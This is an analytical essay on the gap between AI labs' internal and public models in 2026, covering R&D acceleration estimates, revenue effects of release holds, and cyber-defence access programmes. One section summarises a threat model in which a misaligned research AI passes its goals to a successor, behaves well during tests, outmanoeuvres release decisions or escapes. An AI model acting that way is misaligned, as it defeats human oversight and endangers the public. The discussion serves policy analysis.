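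The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

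Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly put its AI-driven speed-up in August at less than twofold, but conceded in confidential text read by METR that the true figure might plausibly be higher than two.

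The last row of the table, in which internal progress doubles, therefore fairly describes what METR thinks has happened at one company, on tasks with clear goals. A better guess for the whole industry is 1.4 times, which would make a five-month lag equal to about 8 points instead of 11.7.

#### Conflicting estimates of the coding speed-up

Estimates of how much AI speeds up individual workers range from almost no speedup to a fourfold speedup. They differ so much partly because researchers asked different people different questions at different times.

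The lowest estimates of AI speed-up come from a trial that METR (2026) began in August 2025. In it, 57 experienced open-source developers listed more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. AI cut working time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in an earlier METR trial and by 4% for the newcomers. These are speed-ups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times, but both confidence intervals include zero effect.

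METR thinks the true effect is probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most. Participants also used the public tools of late 2025, so their results are a weak guide to what a laboratory's staff can do with a newer internal model.

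The highest estimate, a fourfold increase in productivity, comes from a Slack poll of 130 Anthropic employees, which the company reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic had not explained what the employees were asked or how seriously the company took their answers. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its questions and its framing.

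People also tend to think of speed when asked about productivity. In a survey of 349 technical workers early in 2026, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster AI made their work and how much more valuable it made their output. The median answer for speed was 3 times, but the medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times. A researcher may use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week and count this as an enormous speed-up, even though the project barely needed a dashboard. METR's own employees, who knew how badly participants in its first trial had overestimated their gains, gave the lowest answers of any group.

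A forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave an estimate between these extremes, of 2 times. The forecaster treated METR's 1.04 as something like a lower bound and also considered the Anthropic poll and a private estimate of 1.7 times. Because the estimate is an informed judgement about these other figures, it is not independent evidence that the true value lies in the middle.

Even a large speed-up for staff would produce a smaller one for AI progress. The Redwood post works this out for a company whose employees do everything four times as fast while the computing power for their experiments stays the same. It assumes that progress in algorithms is proportional to

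labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45,

so four times the labour gives about 2.15 times the algorithmic progress. Algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress in this model, and larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect, account for the rest. The total is ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or roughly 1.75 times.

The post's author thought the true speed-up of labour at Anthropic was about 1.55 times. By the same formula, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast, which would raise 14 ECI points a year to between 16 and 17. However, the formula's exponents are guesses. With the other values the author considers plausible, a fourfold speed-up of labour could make progress anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

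These figures describe the spring of 2026, while METR's assessment describes the autumn, after agents had improved quickly for several months. It is reasonable to accept that internal models now speed up research noticeably, though a full doubling is less certain. Nobody has yet measured how much a laboratory would lose if its staff used last season's public model instead of the newest internal one. The effect of release limits on the gap depends on that loss, which must be smaller than the benefit of having AI at all.

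### Why the AI Futures author fears a wide gap

*Beware delaying public deployment* discusses two outcomes that a wide gap could lead to once AI can do AI research by itself: an AI with goals that nobody intended takes control, or an AI takes control on behalf of one person or a small group.

The argument concerns a company that finishes a model capable of autonomous research and uses it internally to develop a more capable successor. In the author's view, the first model's goals determine the successor's. If the first model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, it can build the same aims into the successor. A safety check before public release would examine only the successor, after its goals had already been set.

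The author doubts that the check could catch a dangerous successor and keep it from the public. A system capable of taking over might behave well during tests, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. Because it would be extremely useful, a company or country in a race would be under pressure to deploy it anyway. It might also escape, or someone might steal its weights.

So far the argument shows only that checks at release come too late. The author's case that delay does harm rests on the benefits of public access. When many people can use frontier models, no single company or government has them to itself. Journalists, officials and voters can see what AI can do in time to react. Outside researchers can study the latest systems and use them for safety work. Other people can use them to reason better and to coordinate. The author thinks a limited release to selected partners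 would miss most of these benefits.

The post illustrates the danger with *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same group. In it, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. Only the leading company and a few senior officials see the rapid progress that follows, while the public uses models that are months behind, and this contributes to the lack of effective action. The scenario illustrates the mechanism clearly, but the group invented it, so it isn't evidence that events would go that way.

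The two halves of the argument apply at different times. The worry about inherited goals requires an AI that does most of the research with little human direction. Laboratories had not reached that point in the autumn of 2026: OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI cannot yet design its own successor without people. But they may be approaching it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The worry about an unprepared public already applies, because officials and voters are making decisions about AI based on the models they know.

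It is less clear that public release is the best way to inform people. Customers can learn what a model does, but not how much it speeds up its maker's research, which is what the author most wants society to notice. METR learned about that speedup from interviews and internal data. But Anthropic could redact most of what METR saw, which it can't do with a model that millions of people are using. Because public access and disclosure reveal different things, a policy that provided one would not make up for the lack of the other.

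#### The author's doubts

The post is tentative throughout, and its author is "far from confident" that laws delaying release do more harm than good. One reason for doubt is that holding back the first models that could help criminals and terrorists cause a catastrophe would probably reduce the danger in the short term, though the author expects the balance to shift over several years.

The author worries more that public release speeds up AI research elsewhere. Other developers can use a new model to automate their own work or train on its outputs. This would bring dangerous systems closer and shrink the leading developer's head start, which it might otherwise use to work on safety. The author calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of release but still guesses that the benefits outweigh it. A company could sell a model with safeguards that block its use for frontier AI research, as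 Anthropic has begun to try.

The author's main example of an unnecessary delay is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic's staff first used on 24 February 2026 and which was still not public four months later. Anthropic chose most of that delay. The release lag as defined here ends when any equally capable model goes on sale. If Fable 5 was as good as the first Mythos for ordinary work, the lag for such work therefore ended on 9 June, after about three and a half months. The government's directive then made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. In this example, voluntary caution contributed far more to the gap than official limits did.

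A reader of the post suggested that an AI is much more likely to take over from inside the company than after public release. If so, this strengthens the case for controlling internal use but weakens the case for quick release, because releasing a model does not restrain the copy already running inside the company. Release would help only if it alarmed people enough to demand controls.

#### Delay as a first step

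Supporters of release limits can answer that delaying releases may lead to limits on development. A government that has learned to test models and make companies wait could later apply the same powers earlier in a model's development. The post's author finds this "very possible", depending on the circumstances, and asks people who support delays for this reason to admit it, at least to themselves.

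The events of 2026 give this reply some support. Before GPT-5.6 launched, officials learned what it could do, and they could hardly decide when to restrict training without such knowledge. The directive against Anthropic even applied to internal use, though only by foreign staff and for two weeks. But the reviews that officials reportedly planned in August would take place close to release, when staff may have been using the model for months.

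## The view that lost sales would slow the laboratories too

Those who predict that laboratories would keep advancing at full speed while their models stay off the market assume that the laboratories can pay for research without selling the results. Customers now pay for a large share of that research. Anthropic took in $17 billion and spent $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the amended prospectus for its stock-market listing (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A government that stopped such a company from selling its best model might also slow the company's training.

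On this view, a company that can't release a model sells less and so has less cash of its own. Outside money also becomes more expensive, because shareholders want a larger stake for the same sum and lenders want higher interest. The company therefore rents fewer chips or puts off building data centres. With fewer chips, its researchers do fewer experiments and smaller training runs, and the next model arrives later or is weaker.

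Anthropic has made itself unusually dependent on growth. It has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, which is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can pay only if sales keep rising steeply or investors keep investing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves its own successors. A long ban on selling those successors would remove the income that the company expects to use to pay for its chips.

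### Warnings from analysts and from Anthropic

Analysts made parts of this case as soon as the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. David Linthicum, who follows the cloud-computing industry, told Fortune (2026) that sudden intervention has a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might hesitate to ship its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue. His example supports only the first step of the argument, because a company can delay a release without doing less research. He also expected a truce within 48 hours and another clash six weeks later. The controls lasted 18 days, and no second order of that kind is publicly known.

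Oninvest, an investment news site, reported that some observers saw the June order as a "structural regulatory risk". Investors can wait out a single dispute, but they will probably pay less for a company if they think the government could shut down any of its products.

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the June restrictions and says that similar actions could happen again, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard. But the prospectus uses the phrase "material revenue losses" for events in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic also says that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk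 factors include human extinction*.

The passage closest to the full argument is about future rules. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises warnings that new laws or orders could limit the deployment of models and so shrink Anthropic's market, and that competitors in less regulated countries could then innovate and grow faster. The company also told investors that its views on AI safety could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

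A prospectus is weak evidence of what a company expects. Shareholders can sue over a risk the prospectus left out, so lawyers include almost everything, and Anthropic's list of risks takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. The filing shows that the company considers release restrictions a danger to its business, but gives no estimate of how large the danger is.

### How much revenue a weaker model might cost

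Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have compared the revenue of the leading AI company with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They found that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. If a company has to sell a model that is Δ points weaker than the one it could have sold, the fit implies that its revenue is

*R* = *R*₀ × 10^(−Δ/15),

where *R*₀ is what it would have earned with the stronger model.

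If a government adds three months to the release lag and models improve by 14 points a year, the best public model is 3.5 points weaker than it would have been. Revenue is then about 42% lower, since 10^(−3.5/15) is about 0.58.

The last column below uses the Redwood Research formula for labour and computing power to extend the calculation to research. It assumes that computing power for research falls by the same percentage as revenue, while the number of researchers stays the same and the largest training runs keep growing as planned.

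| Added release lag | Public model weaker by (ECI points) | Revenue lower by | Internal progress slower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 0.5 | 7% | 2% |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 16% | 5% |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 42% | 14% |
| 6 months | 7 | 66% | 26% |

With three months of added lag, internal progress would fall from 14 points a year to 12. So if lost revenue reduces research, even a steady lag slows both frontiers, contrary to the simple lag formula. The loss would also compound. After a year, the company's best internal model would be two points weaker than without the added lag, and revenue would fall by about another quarter once models of that generation reached customers.

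These figures are rough upper estimates for a rule that applies to every developer. The fit correlates two quantities that both rose quickly over the same few years. During that time, more businesses learned to use AI and the supply of chips to serve them grew. The forecasters acknowledge that their fit leaves out the share of computing power that companies devote to customers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, somewhat more than the fit implies, but extrapolating from the date alone would have predicted this about as well.

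Customers also compare a model with the alternatives on sale. If officials hold every company's new models for three months, customers will have no better product to switch to, and most will presumably keep buying the existing ones. Some new uses of AI that today's models can't handle will have to wait, and the industry as a whole will lose only the revenue from those uses.

Many customers don't buy the strongest model anyway. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, reproduced July spending data from Ramp, a payments company with 70,000 business customers. The older Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of those customers' spending on Anthropic's models, and Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3%. Fable 5, which was back on sale and much more capable, came third, probably because of its high price.

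Changing supplier also takes work. PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months, but argues that the difficulty of switching lasts longer because customers have built Anthropic's coding tool into the systems that test and release their software. A company that temporarily can't offer its newest model can keep many of these customers on the previous one.

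The loss could exceed the upper figure of 42%, however, if a government holds back one company but not its rivals, because customers can then move to a competitor's stronger model. Anthropic was in that position for the first two weeks of its suspension in June, so its sales are the most useful test available.

### Sales during and after the restrictions

Anthropic's sales grew through the suspension. Its annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), and exceeded $65 billion at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Annualised revenue is the income from a short period, often a month, scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing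 debut* (2026). The two companies may calculate the figure differently.

| Period in 2026 | Release restrictions | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | None | $4.73 billion earned | | Axios |
| May | None | Above $47 billion annualised | | Fortune |
| Second quarter | Anthropic from 12 June, OpenAI from 26 June | $11.6 billion earned | | Nolan |
| End of July | Ended on 1 and 9 July | Above $65 billion annualised | | Axios |
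| Mid-August | None known | | Above $40 billion annualised | Fortune |
| Third quarter | Ended early in the quarter | $17 billion earned | | Nolan |
| End of September | None known | | About $50 billion annualised | Forlini |
| End of November | None known | | About $50 billion annualised | Forlini |

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Nobody who has examined the slowdown seems to attribute it to the suspension, though the timing would fit a delayed effect if customers who lost Fable 5 in June took new projects elsewhere. The prospectus mentions price cuts and discounts that reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Mowshowitz points to a poor reception for several of Anthropic's Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, claims that customers use less AI in summer, and unease about how long Anthropic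 keeps Fable users' data.

The last of these is somewhat connected to government pressure. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* explains that Anthropic began keeping all Fable usage data for 30 days, even for businesses whose data it had promised not to keep, and justified this as a way to prevent the kind of jailbreak that worried officials. A permanent condition on a release, like this one, could reduce sales more than a delay of two or three weeks would.

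The direct loss from the suspension was probably small. Based on Ramp's July ranking, Fable 5 had at most 8.3% of Anthropic's sales. At that share, and with third-quarter revenue of about $185 million a day, the 19 days without it would have cost Anthropic less than $300 million. Ramp's customers may not be typical, and counting sales to Mythos 5 partners would raise the estimate, but many users must have switched to an older Anthropic model, which would lower it.

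OpenAI's revenue this summer better supports the first step of the argument. Willison quotes a report that the company's annualised revenue had risen 35% in the quarter to date, to more than $40 billion, and that the July launch of GPT-5.6 had "jolted" its performance after a slow start to the year. That rise is worth about $28 million a day. If GPT-5.6 caused all of it, and would have done so as soon as it was released, the 13-day hold cost OpenAI about $370 million. The company expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year, or about $370 million every three days.

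In the autumn OpenAI's revenue stopped growing, and by the end of November it was about 20% below the company's plan. Forlini, citing The Wall Street Journal, attributes this at least partly to a poor reception for GPT-6.2. One early tester "genuinely hated" aspects of the model and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) adds that existing customers had not increased their spending. Neither mentions a government restriction. The episode also counts against applying the revenue fit mechanically, because OpenAI's revenue stayed flat even though it launched a new flagship model.

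Run-rate figures are too crude to detect the effect of a short hold. AI shares fell in October on a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). An error of that kind would far exceed a loss of a few hundred million dollars.

### Whether capital became more expensive

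Investors barely reacted to the June order. A contract that let traders bet on Anthropic's value before its listing fell 3.7%, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. Only about $8.6 million was at stake in this market, so the drop is only weak evidence of investors' reaction.

Five months later Anthropic sold about 5.4% of the company for $81 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in what Landymore calls the biggest listing of all time. If the June fall of 3.7% had persisted, it would have had to sell about 5.6% to raise the same amount. Existing owners would have been left with a slightly smaller share, but the company would have had just as much money to spend on chips.

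In December, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing both the amount and its target valuation. Forlini suggests slower growth as one possible reason. Investors probably care more about a slowdown than about its cause, so a company whose revenue stayed flat for several months because of a release ban might also struggle to raise money.

### Users, reviewers and barred staff

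Restrictions could also slow research without affecting revenue, by cutting off information from users. Laboratories increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, and Stratechery argues that real-world use is their most powerful source of material for it. The article cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 subscription buys up to $8,000 worth of Claude or $14,000 worth of OpenAI's Codex at list prices. The companies are also competing for market share, but Stratechery argues that access to usage data is a major reason for such generous terms.

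How much a hold would reduce this information depends on the company's policy and on who still has access. Anthropic said it would not train on the Fable data that it retains. Staff and trusted partners produce some feedback during a limited release, though about 20 partner companies will encounter fewer unusual cases than millions of users would. Losing two weeks of feedback is unlikely to matter much. But OpenAI followed GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 in the autumn, so a hold of two or three months might have forced it to train GPT-6 with almost no feedback from public use of GPT-5.6.

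Reviews take up researchers' time too. Roytburg and Nolan reported that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing for GPT-5.6 during the preview. Anthropic had to build a new classifier, sent senior staff to Washington and promised staff to work alongside government evaluators. Neither company has published how many researchers it moved to this work. Under the Redwood formula, a laboratory that took a tenth of its researchers off model development would progress about 4% more slowly, losing roughly one day of progress a month. A company can reuse some of that work, such as a good safeguard, on later models.

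The ban on foreign nationals affected research most directly. Informal guesses of the foreign share of Anthropic's staff range from 30% to 70%. The Redwood author estimated that AI assistance sped up labour 1.55-fold. If half of Anthropic's researchers lost all of that benefit for the two weeks before the government exempted them, overall progress would have been about 7% slower in that period, a loss of one day. On the same assumptions, a year-long ban would delay progress by nearly four weeks. These figures overstate the loss in one respect, because foreign staff could still use Opus 4.8. But AI does more of the research now than it did in the spring, so a similar order today would slow progress more.

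### Chips for customers or for research

A hold on sales also lets the company use some of the chips that serve customers for research. The switch is fairly easy because reinforcement learning, like answering customers, consists largely of running a model. When OpenAI restricted research on Astra in August, its researchers soon used most of the idle chips for other work.

Companies have usually paid in advance for the computing power that serves their customers, and a data-centre contract lasting several years costs the same whether customers or researchers use the chips. In the first months of a hold, a laboratory may therefore have more computing power for research than before, and internal progress could speed up slightly. Lower revenue begins to affect research only when the company would have signed its next contracts, so a longer hold could eventually slow progress.

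Anthropic could quickly cut the computing power it buys under short-term commitments. It blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on this capacity, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. With fewer customers to serve, it could drop the short-term capacity and keep the rest for research. Each dollar of lost sales would therefore reduce research funding by much less than a dollar.

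Lost sales would free only some of a laboratory's chips for research. Serving customers who fall back on an older model still takes chips, and customers who use Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon may be using chips that Anthropic can't reassign. Demand also affects how much new capacity a company can order. Suppliers and lenders commit to new data centres because they expect customers to fill them, and they might not do so for a laboratory that could use the capacity only for its own experiments.

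Investors might pay for capability that nobody can buy yet if they expect it to produce large profits later. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand when it filed. It raised part of that money, and later $81 billion from its listing, in a year when it had held its strongest model back from the public for months. Shareholders would also find it hard to stop spending on unreleased models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters and that a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board.

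But those investors were buying shares in a company that already had annual sales of tens of billions of dollars and had released a version of the model it held back. They have not shown that they would finance several generations of models with no release date. OpenAI's difficulties suggest that investors can lose enthusiasm even for a company with $50 billion in annualised revenue.

### How long the money would last

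Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. With no revenue, it could have covered costs at the third-quarter level for about two years. But those costs had risen by about 65% in a single quarter, and the commitments of $895.4 billion are six times its reserves. If spending kept growing, the money would run out much sooner.

A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If that is all cash, it would last almost three years at the present rate of spending. If revenue were 42% lower, OpenAI would burn an additional $21 billion a year, before any savings on chips, and the cash would last about two years.

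Both companies would cut spending before they ran out of cash. Managers who expected lower sales would reduce new orders for chips within months, but most of those chips would have arrived a year or more later. A hold would therefore probably have to last at least several months, and apply to one model after another, before lost revenue slowed training at either company. It could slow training sooner by raising the cost of capital if it coincided with an attempt to raise money. An order like the one in June would have done more damage in the first week of November, when Anthropic was about to sell its shares.

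A smaller developer with six months of cash and a single product might have to stop training during a release hold that Anthropic or OpenAI could get through on their cash reserves.

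## The case for delaying release

Supporters of delayed release accept that public models will lag behind internal ones. They argue that a gap of a few months is worthwhile as long as people who defend computer systems can use the stronger model during that time to repair software before attackers have anything as good.

### From GPT-2 to Project Glasswing

In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, to produce propaganda. Between February and November it published larger and larger versions of the model and shared it with selected partners. OpenAI wanted to give people "time to assess the properties of these models" and discuss their effects on society before each further release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the London defence think tank RUSI, treats this staged release as the precedent for the partner programmes of 2026.

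The extra months in 2019 were mainly for study, because nobody could repair the public's susceptibility to propaganda. Software makers can fix a flaw in a program, and attackers can no longer exploit it on machines that have the update. A delay can therefore achieve more when a model's main danger is its ability to hack.

Anthropic relied on this reasoning on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to the partners in Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from another think tank, calls Glasswing a "differential access program", meaning that it deliberately gives some organisations the model before others. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a similar scheme for security researchers. In its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent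 serious misuse of such a model. It also expected many other companies to build equally capable models soon.

### How long a head start has to be

An attacker has to find a flaw and develop an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of it. A defender has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, write a patch and get users to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but the defender's later steps still depend heavily on people.

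Suppose defenders get a model *H* days before attackers get a comparable one, and it takes *T* days to go from finding a flaw to having the patch on most users' machines. Defenders then finish in time only with the flaws they find in the first

*H* − *T*

days. If *T* is longer than *H*, they finish none of them in time.

Anthropic reported in May that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can update. That puts about 59 days between finding a bug and publishing its details, not counting the time needed to check the bug. A 90-day head start would therefore protect users against flaws found in the first month, while a 13-day head start would protect almost nobody except users of programs that update themselves within days, such as web browsers.

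Patches probably take longer than two weeks to write on average. The two-week average presumably leaves out bugs that are still unpatched, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported by then.

It is harder to say when Glasswing's head start ended. Fable 5 went on public sale 63 days after the Mythos announcement, but with safeguards that blocked much of its hacking ability. Such safeguards prolong the head start as long as attackers fail to get around them.

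### How large the cyber advance was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. On this combined scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a large improvement, especially in simulations of multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had completed it.

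If other developers had kept to the trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview around November. Officials restricted GPT-5.6 in June because they thought it was similarly capable, which suggests that OpenAI caught up much sooner. A lead over the trend is therefore a poor guide to how long defenders have before a second company catches up.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

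Holding back Mythos Preview kept a large improvement in exploit writing away from attackers, which is what supporters of delay want. However, defenders could already have used public models to find flaws, so they may have gained less from early access than the size of the advance suggests. Their clearest benefit was in checking reported flaws. A model that can write a working exploit can show that a flaw is real and how serious it is, which saves reviewers time.

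### What Glasswing found and repaired

Anthropic and Glasswing's roughly 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the programme's first weeks. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

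Companies that own their code can repair it quickly. Microsoft's monthly update fixed 118 vulnerabilities in May (Bicer, *Patch Tuesday May 2026*, 2026) and 570 in July (Bicer, *Patch Tuesday July 2026*). Neither count separates flaws that AI found from the rest.

Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic has used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes a running count of the results (Anthropic, 2026). A mailing-list post at Openwall (2026) quotes the May figures for reports and patches.

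| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, they would patch around 40 during a 13-day hold and around 290 in three months. Clearing the November backlog would take them nearly four years. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to report bugs more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

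The backlog includes reports that need no patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, and some of these will be wrong. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes bugs that someone had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Some maintainers also fix bugs without announcing it, which makes the patch count too low.

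VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more negative. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published during the year. Attackers had exploited two of them, including a critical flaw in the publishing platform Ghost that let anyone read its database without logging in. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have repaired the useful ones first. The count is consistent with both explanations.

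VulnCheck also found that Anthropic had marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates. It attributes these to delay, because someone else becomes more likely to discover and fix a flaw as time passes. If so, people without early access to Mythos were finding many of the same bugs, and attackers could presumably find them too.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the figures as early as May. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic now publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check the full account against it. The fingerprints partly address his complaint, but they cover only about a fifth of the findings, and most of the details remain secret until maintainers have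 had time to respond.

Anthropic reports that in three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. Many organisations can start repairs with a public model like this one. Delaying the restricted model's release further would not provide the engineers needed to write and test patches.

A patch protects only those who install it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. Sultan (2026) reported in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* that, according to Verizon, organisations had fully fixed only about a quarter of the listed flaws found in their systems, and repair times had increased. A model that is good at exploiting known flaws is especially dangerous to organisations that update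 slowly.

### The federal clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 also called for a clearinghouse to collect reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. The Treasury Department hosts it with help from CISA, Homeland Security and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

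Gold Eagle checks incoming reports of software flaws, removes duplicates and passes the flaws to software makers through an existing disclosure system at Carnegie Mellon University, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. It also tries to keep organisations from scanning the same code twice and to identify the most urgent repairs. If it works, maintainers could spend less effort on duplicate and unimportant reports.

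The administration does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has handled or how many of them companies have repaired. Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs rather than ordering companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. Luta Security, a consultancy that specialises in vulnerability disclosure, argued that a disclosure programme or clearinghouse needs internal processes to handle the reports it receives.

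Gold Eagle's success also depends on companies trusting it with information about unrepaired flaws, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. The Congressional Research Service warned that concentrating such data in federal systems could attract hackers. A hacker who stole a list of confirmed flaws before the patches were ready would gain the head start intended for defenders.

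### Leaks from a limited release

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web, they belonged to a private Discord group that collects information about unreleased models, and apparently guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic had named earlier models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, which helped them get in. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the group had used the model continuously for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

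This was a serious failure, but it gave the model to only a handful of curious people, whereas a public release without safeguards would have made it available to any criminal who could pay. A limited release can still delay widespread misuse even if a few outsiders gain access. It is much less reliable against a foreign intelligence service, which has more skill and patience than a Discord group. Such services also don't have to wait for the newest model. RUSI notes that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets, using a commercially available model and its own supporting software.

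Every additional partner increases the risk of a leak but also adds people who can make repairs. Since August, Anthropic has let business customers have their code scanned by Mythos 5 without using the model directly, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This reduces the conflict because customers receive a list of flaws in their own software, which is far less useful to an attacker than the model. Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work.

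### Who gets access, and who decides

Defenders not on the partner list have to protect themselves without the model, and in the summer of 2026 they included most of America's allies. Chatham House recounts that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later when the Commerce Department banned foreign access. The trusted organisations that regained access on 26 June were all American. Chatham House argues that excluding foreign defenders and safety institutes leaves the United States less prepared for an international crisis, because it weakens the shared evidence and cooperation needed to respond.

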